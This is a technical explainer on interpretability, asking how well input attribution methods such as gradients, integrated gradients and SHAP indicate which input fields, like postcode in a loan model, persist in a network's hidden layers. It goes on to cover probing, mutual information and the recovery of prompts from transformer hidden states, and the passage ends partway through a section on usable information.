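# How well input attribution predicts which input fields a neural network carries through its hidden layers

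## Attribution, hidden layers and what it means for a field to survive

Input attribution methods score how much each part of a neural network's input contributed to the network's output. Engineers use the scores to explain single predictions, debug models and look for discrimination. The scores relate the input to the output and don't directly describe the hidden layers in between, where the network computes its intermediate values. Concluding that the hidden layers carried a high-scoring input through, or dropped a low-scoring one along the way, therefore requires a further assumption.

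Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network whose only inputs are the applicant's income, age and postcode. An auditor runs an attribution method, finds a low score for postcode, and wants to know whether postcode is absent from the hidden layers.

The question reflects a familiar worry in lending and insurance, that an input can act as a proxy for a protected attribute. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) gives the example of a customer's postcode, which is commonly used in insurance quotes but could be a proxy for ethnicity. Keeping protected attributes out of a model does not remove the problem because, as *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out, ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information. Deleting the suspect input does not reliably help either. Bogiatzis-Gibbons,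 Charles and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, that the bias may just move to the remaining inputs.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) imagines a vendor that computes attribution scores to find out whether its model rejected a loan applicant because of her age, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers a regulator who uses attribution to check a credit model's reliance on zip code. Both checks concern the model's decision, whereas the auditor wants to know what the hidden layers carry. The difference can matter if a bank builds another model, perhaps one that sets interest rates, on the hidden layers of its approval model. If those layers still carry postcode, the new model can use it, however little the approval score depended on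 it.

A *field* is a named part of the input: a column of a record such as postcode, a channel of an image, a physical variable in a simulation, or a span of tokens (the word fragments that a language model takes as input). Ethnicity is not a field of the loan model because nobody enters it, though someone might infer it from the postcode. Much of the research on the insides of networks concerns tokens or inferred properties, and its findings apply to a column of a bank's records only if there is a reason they should.

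### Layers, activations and gradients

Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, introduces neural networks with an example that has three inputs, four hidden units and one output. The loan model can be smaller still. Let the bank rescale each field to run from 0 to 1, and replace the postcode with a number, say the share of past borrowers in that area who repaid. The network then computes two intermediate values and combines them:

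$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2\cdot\text{income} + \text{age}), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; \text{postcode}),$$

$$\text{score} = h_1 + 0.1\,h_2 .$$

The multipliers 2, 1 and 0.1 are *weights*, picked by hand here but set by training in a real network. The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. Without nonlinear functions like this one, a stack of linear steps would be equivalent to a single linear step.

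An *activation* is the value that one unit takes on a particular input. For an applicant with income 0.6, age 0.4 and postcode 0.5, the activations are h₁ = 1.6 and h₂ = 0.5, and the score is 1.65. A *layer* is a set of units at the same depth, and a *hidden layer* is the set of activations at one depth between input and output. This network has one hidden layer with two activations. Deeper networks have many hidden layers, each computed from the one before. Ye calls a plain stack of such layers a multilayer perceptron.

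Anyone can see where postcode goes in the loan model by reading the weights, but this stops working for networks that are only slightly larger. A multilayer perceptron with three inputs, hidden layers of four and five units and a single output already has 47 weights and biases (a bias is a constant added at a unit), and postcode may affect every activation in it. Tracing postcode through such a network therefore requires measurements.

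The *gradient*, the simplest of these, is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes slightly while the others stay fixed. For the applicant above, it is 2 for income, 1 for age and 0.1 for postcode. An auditor who uses the gradient as the attribution score would therefore score postcode far below the other two fields.

So far every route from input to output runs through the hidden layer. Many networks also have *skip connections*, links that carry activations past one or more layers. Engineers adopted them largely because they make very deep networks easier to train, an effect that *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) sets out to explain. The loan model acquires one if the bank adds a direct link from postcode to the output with weight 0.3:

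$$\text{score} = h_1 + 0.1\,h_2 + 0.3\cdot\text{postcode}.$$

This skip connection uses addition, but others use concatenation, which places the carried values next to a later layer's activations. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), for example, describes a design that appends the whole input to every hidden layer.

In networks built around additive skip connections, the group of layers that one such connection passes over is a *block*. Each block takes in the current activations and adds its own output to them. Write r₀ for the input once the network has turned it into a list of numbers, and B_k for the computation in block k. Then

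$$r_k = r_{k-1} + B_k(r_{k-1}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_\ell = r_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} B_k(r_{k-1}).$$

The running sum r is called the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, gives this equation for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's blocks alternate between two types. The starting term r₀ stays in the sum at every depth, though a later block may add a term that cancels part of it.

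To miss nothing, an auditor would have to inspect a *cut*, which is a set of activations through which every path from input to output must pass. In the original loan model, the hidden layer is a cut. Once the bank adds the direct link, the hidden layer alone is no longer a cut, because postcode can also reach the output through the link. The hidden layer and the value on the link together form one. In a residual network, the complete residual stream between two blocks is a cut, but the output of a single block usually is not.

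### Three quantities that are easy to merge

"Does the network use postcode?" can mean at least three things, and a different measurement answers each.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) gives the standard definition of *attribution*: for a network F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). This definition concerns the output and does not involve the hidden layers. An auditor computes attributions with a scoring rule, often one built from gradients, for one applicant or as an average over many. Many rules also need a *baseline*, a reference input such as an average applicant, against which to measure each contribution.

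*Recoverability* is how accurately a stated kind of decoder can reconstruct the field from a hidden layer's activations, regardless of the network's output. Researchers usually measure it by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts the field from the activations, and testing it on new examples. The kind of decoder must be stated because a stronger one can extract more from the same activations. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats its measurements as relative to the decoder, not as estimates of how much Shannon information a layer holds.

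In the loan model, a probe can recover postcode exactly from the hidden layer because h₂ is a copy of it. The probe can only narrow down income, even though income has twenty times the gradient, because the layer holds only the combination 2·income + age. An income of 0.6 at age 0.4 gives the same value, 1.6, as an income of 0.5 at age 0.6. Fields in real data are also correlated. If richer applicants live in particular areas, a probe may partly reconstruct postcode from a layer that only income reached.

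The *through-layer effect* concerns the output and a hidden layer together. It is the change in the output when a field's value changes only in what the given hidden layer receives. To write it down, let h(x) be the activations of the layer and s(x) whatever the skip connections carry around it, so that the output is G(h(x), s(x)). Let x′ be the same applicant with a different postcode. The through-layer effect of that change is

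$$G\big(h(x'),\, s(x)\big) - G\big(h(x),\, s(x)\big).$$

The auditor measures the through-layer effect by running the network on x′, copying the layer's activations into the run on x, and recording how much the output changes. Researchers call this *patching*. If the postcode value rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the through-layer effect is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, with or without the direct link. The full change in the score is also 0.04 in the original model, but it is 0.16 with the direct link, because the link adds 0.12 that bypasses the hidden layer.

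The through-layer effect is based on work on what networks compute internally, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. To test whether a location inside the network holds the sum of the first two, one can run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations at that location with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the location holds that sum, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The through-layer effect applies the same swap to two inputs that differ in one field.

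Geiger and colleagues also build a tiny network to show why a successful probe is not enough. One hidden unit holds the third number exactly, so a probe on that unit would score perfectly, but the unit's weight in the output is zero. The third number reaches the output through a different unit. In the loan model, changing the weight 0.1 to zero and leaving out the direct link gives postcode no attribution and no through-layer effect, while h₂ remains a perfect copy of it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes the availability of information from its causal use, and *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concludes that a thorough analysis has to examine both.

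### The shortcut and its two inferences

Predicting one of the three quantities from another is useful because some take more computation to measure than others. Gradients come from a *backward pass*, which starts at the output and works back to the inputs. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that a single backward pass gives the derivative of one output with respect to every input, whereas the forward alternative needs a separate pass for each input. For a credit model with 200 fields, computing all 200 gradient scores for one applicant takes a small multiple of the computation needed to score that applicant once. Some attribution methods repeat the backward pass many times, but the total computation is still modest.

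Each field and layer needs its own trained probe, so 200 fields and 50 layers require 10,000 probes, even if the auditor tries only one kind. Patching needs no training, but it does need a separate run for each combination of field, layer, applicant and replacement value. Geiger and colleagues tested 14 intermediate quantities (relations between phrases, not input fields) at 11 layers of the language model BERT, which is tiny by present standards. The 154 experiments averaged 1.15 hours each, or about 177 hours of computing in total. The number of runs grows much faster if parts of the network interact. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete causal account of n components requires 2ⁿ forward passes, which is more than a million for 20 components. The same paper cautions that gradient-based scores, which take little compute, can be an unreliable approximation to what interventions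 measure.

The shortcut, then, is to compute attribution and read the rest off it. It rests on two inferences:

- If a field has high attribution, the network carries it through the hidden layers.
- If a field has low attribution, the network has dropped it before or within the hidden layers.

There is some reason to expect that fields with high attribution scores survive through the hidden layers and fields with low scores do not. A field can affect the output only through some path to it, and in a network without skip connections every such path crosses every hidden layer. Training rewards a network for getting the output right, so there seems to be little pressure to preserve a field that hardly affects the output. However, Barez and colleagues observe that attribution methods show which inputs matter for a prediction but not how the network represents them from layer to layer, and that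 a layer can hold leftover information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

How well attribution predicts what a network keeps also depends on what "carries" and "dropped" mean. If the question is whether postcode influences approvals through a certain layer, it concerns the through-layer effect, and attribution at least measures influence on the same output. The bank's auditor needs to know more if the bank may reuse its hidden layers. A low attribution score then helps only if it implies that postcode can't be recovered from those layers, and a small influence on the approval score doesn't establish that.

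## How a field's attribution score is computed and what can distort it

A low attribution score for postcode depends on the scoring rule as well as the network. Different rules can rank the same applicant's fields differently, and most rules also require choices, such as a baseline, that can change a field's rank.

### Five scoring rules

Write F for the network's output, x for the applicant and x′ for the baseline, and suppose for now that each field is a single number. In this notation, the gradient for field i is

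$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient takes no account of how large the field's value is. *Gradient times input* multiplies the two:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant, then multiplies by the distance that the field travels:

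$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points on the line.

*Shapley values* come from economics, where they divide a shared cost among participants. The procedure starts at the baseline, switches the fields one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much the output changes at each switch. A field's score is its average change over all n! orderings π of the n fields:

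$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(x_{P_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}}\big) - F\big(x_{P_\pi(i)}\big)\Big].$$

Here P_π(i) is the set of fields that come before i in the ordering, and x_S takes the applicant's values for the fields in S and the baseline's values for the rest. Because n! grows fast, programs estimate the average from samples. SHAP, the best-known family of such methods, usually draws many baselines from the training data.

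*Replacement*, or ablation, switches a single field to its baseline value and leaves the others alone:

$$F(x) - F\big(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i\big).$$

In the original loan model, with a baseline of zeros, the four rules other than the gradient all give 1.2 for income, 0.4 for age and 0.05 for postcode. These values add up to the applicant's score. The four rules give the same values because this network is linear between the baseline and the applicant.

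The scores stop agreeing once fields interact. Suppose a bank lends either the amount the applicant's income supports (x₁) or the amount the collateral supports (x₂), whichever is smaller, so F = min(x₁, x₂). Sundararajan and colleagues use this function, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros, to compare integrated gradients with Shapley values. The other scores follow from the formulas.

| Rule | Income limit (x₁ = 1) | Collateral limit (x₂ = 3) |
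|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Replacement | 1 | 1 |

The income limit is the smaller amount at every point along the straight line, so it gets the whole integrated gradient. In the Shapley calculation, the output stays at 0 until both fields have switched, so the field that switches second gets the full change. Replacement gives each field a score of 1, because replacing either one reduces the loan to 0. These scores add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1.

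None of these answers is a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring integrated gradients to Shapley values here is somewhat subjective. They had hoped to settle such choices with axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples to their claims that integrated gradients was the unique method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that single it out within a class of methods, but these justify the method only to an auditor who accepts them.

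### Saturation and completeness

The gradient has a particular weakness, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with a network of one input and one ReLU:

$$F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the network has *saturated*, so the gradient is 0. Gradient times input is therefore also 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. An income field could behave like this if income above some level no longer raised the output of the bank's model. A rich applicant's income would then have a gradient of zero even though it had secured the loan.

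Integrated gradients looks at the whole line. With baseline 0, the points on it are 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below one half and 0 afterwards, so

$$\text{IG} = (2-0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\,d\alpha\right) = 2\cdot\tfrac12 = 1,$$

which is exactly the change in the output. This always happens. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

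Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \text{IG}_i .$$

This property is called *completeness*. Integrated gradients has it for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, including ReLU networks, and Shapley values have it too. If the integrated gradients scores don't add up to the difference in output, the program has used too few points. But completeness fixes only the total, so two complete methods can divide it differently, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do in the lending example.

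### From many numbers to one field

Postcode in the loan model is one number. A channel of an image or a temperature map contains thousands, and gradient-based rules give a score to each. Someone then has to turn those scores into one score for the field. The usual options are the signed sum, the sum of absolute values, and the norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Here are made-up scores for three weather variables at four grid cells:

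| Field | Scores | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 6, −4, 0, 0 | 2 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Humidity | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Wind | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 |

Humidity ranks highest by signed sum, wind by sum of absolute values, and temperature by norm. Wind's signed sum is zero, the lowest of the three, because wind raises the forecast at two cells and lowers it equally at the other two. Only the signed sums preserve completeness. They add up to 10, the total change in output. The norm favours fields with a few large scores. The absolute sum and the norm also tend to grow with the number of cells, which can inflate the score of a variable with a finer grid.

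Replacement and Shapley values can avoid the problem by switching the whole field at once, but they then measure something slightly different, the effect of the field as a unit.

These choices arise in *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026), which computes attributions for physical variables in Aurora, a weather model from Microsoft. A user picks one number to explain, such as the average humidity about 1.5 km above a box around Zurich, and selects some input variables. For integrated gradients, the baseline is a blurred copy of the selected variables, while the unselected ones keep their actual values along the whole path.

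The scores therefore divide up the total effect of blurring the selected variables, and that total depends on which variables are selected. For one January forecast of Alpine humidity, the total was −2.76 × 10⁻⁴ with humidity alone, −2.71 × 10⁻⁴ with temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure levels) added, and −3.14 × 10⁻⁴ with five variables. Humidity scores from these different runs are not directly comparable. In a summer forecast for Zurich, temperature contributed positively to the south-east of the city and negatively near Lyon, so adding up the signed scores over the map would hide part of its influence.

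### Baselines and averages

Every integrated gradient contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a field whose value equals the baseline scores zero no matter how steeply the output depends on it. If the loan model's baseline changes from zeros to an average applicant with income 0.5, age 0.4 and postcode value 0.3, the scores become 0.2 for income, 0 for age and 0.02 for postcode. Age drops from second place to last because the applicant being scored is of average age. Shapley values and replacement give the same result.

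Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and for which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image. Such a baseline is harder to find for a weather map or a loan application, where zero may be an ordinary value or an impossible one. The blurred baseline for Aurora keeps the broad weather pattern, so the scores mostly reflect finer detail. A variable that mattered only through its large-scale average would score low.

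Espeholt, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied MetNet-2, Google's network for forecasting rain, in *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks*. They instead set each input to its minimum value, because the predicted probability of rain was then close to zero. They averaged the attributions over space, predictions and samples to get one score for each variable, and ranked 612 atmospheric variables by score.

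Averaging a field's attribution scores can hide how much the field matters in particular cases. Suppose postcode changes the score of 1% of applicants by 5 points and does nothing for the rest, while age changes everyone's by 0.1. The mean absolute scores are 0.05 and 0.1, so postcode ranks below age although it decides some cases outright. If postcode instead raised half of the applicants' scores by 1 and lowered the other half by 1, its mean signed score would be zero. In MetNet-2, the importance of a variable also changed with the forecast horizon. Absolute vorticity, a measure of the air's rotation, mattered little for the next few hours and much more at twelve. When Espeholt and colleagues kept only the top 260, 150 or 100 variables, forecasts got worse, especially at later hours, so the variables with low average scores had still been contributing.

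### Correlated fields and unrealistic inputs

Suppose the bank's records contain a salary field that, after rescaling, always equals income. The term 2·income in the loan model could then be income + salary, 2·salary, or 5·income − 3·salary without changing any real applicant's score. With a baseline of zeros, though, the income attribution for an applicant with income 0.6 is 1.2 in the original network and 0.6, 0 and 3 in the other three. Which version the bank ends up with may depend on chance during training. A low income attribution correctly describes the network it was computed for, but it is a poor guide to what the next training run would produce.

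*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a computer-checked proof that when fields are strongly correlated, no ranking of all the fields can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. If one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on salary, a faithful ranking must change between them, so it can't be stable.

Correlation also makes it harder to replace a field sensibly. Drawing a new salary at random from other applicants can pair a low income with a high salary, a combination absent from the training data. Drawing it only from applicants with similar values in the other fields keeps the inputs realistic but can give a high score to a field that the network does not use.

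Suppose F = x₁, x₂ always equals x₁, and an applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 1 in a population whose average is 0. Learning x₂ first moves the expected output from 0 to 1, because it also tells us x₁. Learning x₂ after x₁ changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, 0.5, even though F does not contain x₂. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that report the same fault.

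Integrated gradients can also be distorted by unrealistic inputs on the straight line from baseline to applicant. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolate this effect with functions of two inputs. They move a bump in the function around a circle, always far from a fixed point, and record the attribution at that point. The integrated gradients change substantially when the bump crosses the line from the baseline to the point. On photographs, most of the attribution builds up early on the path, while the image is still far from the one being explained.

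Their alternative averages the output over a distribution of possible inputs that gradually narrows around the real one. This reduces the effect of the bump but doesn't remove it. On a small tabular dataset, each explanation took about 1.5 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for integrated gradients.

### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known tests that can at least rule out bad attribution methods. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attributions before and after. If the scores hardly change, they can't reflect what the network has learned. In a companion test, they trained the network on shuffled labels.

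The plain gradient passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass through each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still looked like the original picture, and rankings by absolute value stayed similar, but the signs changed so much that the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input, and integrated gradients multiplies by the input's difference from a baseline, so the object's outline remains visible whatever the weights are.

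Later work cast doubt on using these tests to choose between methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the outcome depended on the task. In a picture of a single digit, both a trained and an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps are weak evidence against a method. When they designed tasks where the two networks should differ, such as detecting whether half of the digit was missing, guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) re-ran the tests and found that every method that left the backpropagated gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized.

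Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic fault in the randomisation test. Pure noise scores very well on it, since two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, was better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients at finding image regions that changed the prediction when blurred.

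The tests are still used as a minimum requirement. Koprolin and colleagues ran them on Aurora in 2026 and found that randomising the whole model removed nearly all structure from the maps. They treat this result as necessary for a trustworthy attribution but not sufficient.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) apply to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. *Linear* means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each field, then a field's score depends only on its own function.

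The theorems ask whether such a score can reveal how the output behaves near the applicant, for example whether it rises, falls or stays flat as one field changes. They need two assumptions:

- The field can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

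A network with one input shows the idea. With a single field, completeness forces the score to be F(x) − F(x′). Take x = 2 and baseline 0 again. Each of these functions gets a score of 1:

- F(x) = x/2, which is rising at x = 2
- F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat there
- F(x) = 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x afterwards, which is falling there

A zero score is no more informative. The function F(x) = |x − 1| equals 1 at both the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, so x gets a score of 0, yet the function's slope at x = 2 is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same construction works for one field among many, for any applicant and any score.

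They state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose an auditor uses the score to decide whether the output is flat or rising in postcode near this applicant. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of a correct verdict over all the flat models, and sensitivity the worst-case chance over all the rising ones. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 1.

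Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues give little evidence that attribution works better on trained networks than in this worst case, at least for questions about small changes around one input. They used five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising a field would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the field at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

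The gradient accurately describes how the model's output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input. Most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly. A complete attribution method divides the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline among the input fields.

For anything in between, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the network directly. An auditor who wants to know whether postcode affects this applicant's score can try many postcodes and check whether the score changes. Trying only one replacement value may miss an effect. In the example F(x) = |x − 1|, replacing 2 with 0 leaves the output unchanged, but replacing it with 1 changes it. The number of queries needed grows quickly when many fields are tested at once. For ten fields and a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 queries would detect a small effect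 more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### How far methods disagree

Recent comparisons suggest that the choice of method still matters a great deal. Murphy and Shrestha applied eight methods to small ReLU networks trained on three tables of data, covering bicycle hire, Californian house prices and wine quality. They scored each method by what happened when they acted on its ranking, but did not compare the rankings directly.

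One test replaced the top fifth of fields, ranked by absolute score, with average values. For house prices, this moved the prediction by 1.40 standard deviations when the scores came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The prediction moved by 1.01 with integrated gradients and 1.02 with KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values. The top fifth must have differed between methods for at least some houses.

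Another test checked the signs of the scores by restoring fields in order from the most positive score to the most negative, then in reverse, and measuring the gap between the two prediction curves. If the signs are right, the gap should be large and positive. For house prices it was 2.35 for KernelSHAP and 2.23 for integrated gradients, but 0.02 for the plain gradient and −0.39 for SmoothGrad. The last two results are partly a matter of definition, since a gradient gives the direction of a small change and not the effect of the field's actual value.

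Attribution methods sometimes agree. For the Zurich forecast, Koprolin and colleagues compared integrated gradients with a method that masks random parts of one variable at a time, and both highlighted similar regions, though they compared only one forecast, and did so by eye. In the house-price test, the method whose top fields mattered most when removed was also one of the worst at predicting whether a field would raise or lower the price.

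## How to measure whether a hidden layer still contains a field

Attribution scores describe the output, so an auditor who wants to know whether postcode is still in a hidden layer has to measure the layer itself. Information theory offers an obvious tool, *mutual information*, which is the amount by which seeing the layer's activations h reduces uncertainty about the field a:

$$I(a;h) = H(a) - H(a\mid h).$$

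H(a) is the uncertainty about the field before the activations are known, and H(a | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the bank's postcode field only distinguishes two equally common kinds of area, so H(a) is 1 bit. If the activations always determine the kind of area, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they are unrelated to it, the mutual information is 0. If they always make one of the two kinds 90% likely, it is about 0.53 bits.

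Mutual information obeys the *data processing inequality*, which says that processing a signal can't add information about its source. If a network computes its second hidden layer from the first alone, then

$$I(a;h_2) \le I(a;h_1).$$

In a network without skip connections, a field that has vanished completely from one layer therefore can't come back in a later one. With skip connections, the same holds for successive cuts through the network. The auditor can rarely use this result, because fields rarely vanish completely in this sense.

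The two loan applicants from earlier, with incomes of 0.6 and 0.5, shared an h₁ of 1.6. If we change the weight on income from 2 to 2.001, their activations become 1.6006 and 1.6005. If the bank records its fields to two decimal places, anyone can now read the income from the last digits of the activation. After multiplying the activation by 100, the part after the decimal point is .06 for an income of 0.60 and .05 for an income of 0.50. The layer now has all the information about both income and age, although the change in the weight moves the loan score by at most 0.001.

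Mutual information depends only on whether different inputs stay different, not on how hard they are to tell apart. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which each sentence is assigned a unique number. That number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of the language model BERT do.

Mutual information is also hard to use when a field is continuous. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains that the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer can be infinite, and that with a finite dataset it can be the same for many different networks. Researchers have obtained more varied estimates by sorting activations into bins, but in a network without randomness those estimates can reflect how tightly the activations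 cluster.

This matters for a well-known theory that deep learning classifiers learn by compression, shedding information about the input while keeping what predicts the label. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews this theory. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* recounts that, in later experiments, one group found no compression in ReLU networks while another found some, and that the choice of estimator strongly affected the results.

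### Language models keep nearly everything

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right, almost surely map different prompts to different last-token states. The last-token state is the list of activations at the final position of the prompt, which the model uses to predict the next token.

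The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It also assumes that the network's components are *real-analytic*, meaning very smooth functions that equal their own power series near every point. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number T of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Write r(s; θ) for the last-token state of prompt s when the weights are θ. Then, with probability one,

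$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T).$$

The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights:

$$d(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

This function is real-analytic because the network is. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve in a plane has no area. One choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass that token through are enough. If they differ earlier, Nikolaou and colleagues set the weights so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the two prompts collide. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any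 pair collides is also zero.

The probability of a collision stays at zero after every step of gradient descent. Each step is a real-analytic function of the weights and, except on a set with zero volume, only stretches and bends the space of weights. It therefore can't flatten a region that has volume onto a set that has none.

If the bank writes its loan applications as prompts, two applications that differ only in postcode produce different last-token states, whether or not the model's answer depends on postcode. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately. Every field in the prompt therefore has the maximum possible mutual information with each layer, so mutual information is useless for ranking fields.

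The theorem is about an idealised network. Von Strauss notes that it omits gradient clipping and low-precision training, both common in practice, and that ReLU networks fall slightly outside the formal proof. It also assumes finitely many prompts. The loan model's two hidden activations can't keep every combination of three continuous fields distinct, whatever its weights.

The experiments are still consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the last-token states of all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs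 per model. Again they found no collisions.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits caused no collisions either. Rounding the activations is a harsher test because it can merge states directly. Von Strauss found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt. It needs the hidden states at every position of one layer, whereas the theorem needs only a single state. Because the model reads from left to right, the state at the first position depends only on the first token. SipIt runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, including 10 that were random strings of tokens. It took an average of 28 seconds per prompt when using gradients to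 pick promising candidates, compared with over an hour when trying tokens in random order.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the same model with a different search. They adjust a continuous stand-in for each token until the hidden state matches, then look for the nearest real tokens. On 10-token prompts, exact recovery rose from 66.9% to 97.5% when they allowed more steps and checked more candidates. Most errors were on space-prefixed tokens. The tokens missed most often were very common ones such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose representations lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover.

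On the same 100 prompts, their two settings recovered 73% and 96%, and SipIt recovered 100%. The hidden states were the same each time, so the differences came from the method used to read them.

### Information for a limited reader

SipIt is an unusually powerful reader because it has a copy of the network and can run it thousands of times. A model that the bank builds on top of its hidden layers would be far less capable. Any claim about whether a layer still contains a field must therefore be about whether some limited reader can recover it.

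Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. Choose a set V of allowed readers, for example all linear ones. Each reader f takes the activations and returns a probability for every value of the field. The uncertainty that remains is the average log loss of the best reader in the set:

$$H_V(a\mid h) = \inf_{f\in V}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[h](a)\big].$$

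Let H_V(a | ∅) be the same quantity when the readers see no activations and have to guess. The *V-information* is the difference:

$$I_V(h\to a) = H_V(a\mid\varnothing) - H_V(a\mid h).$$

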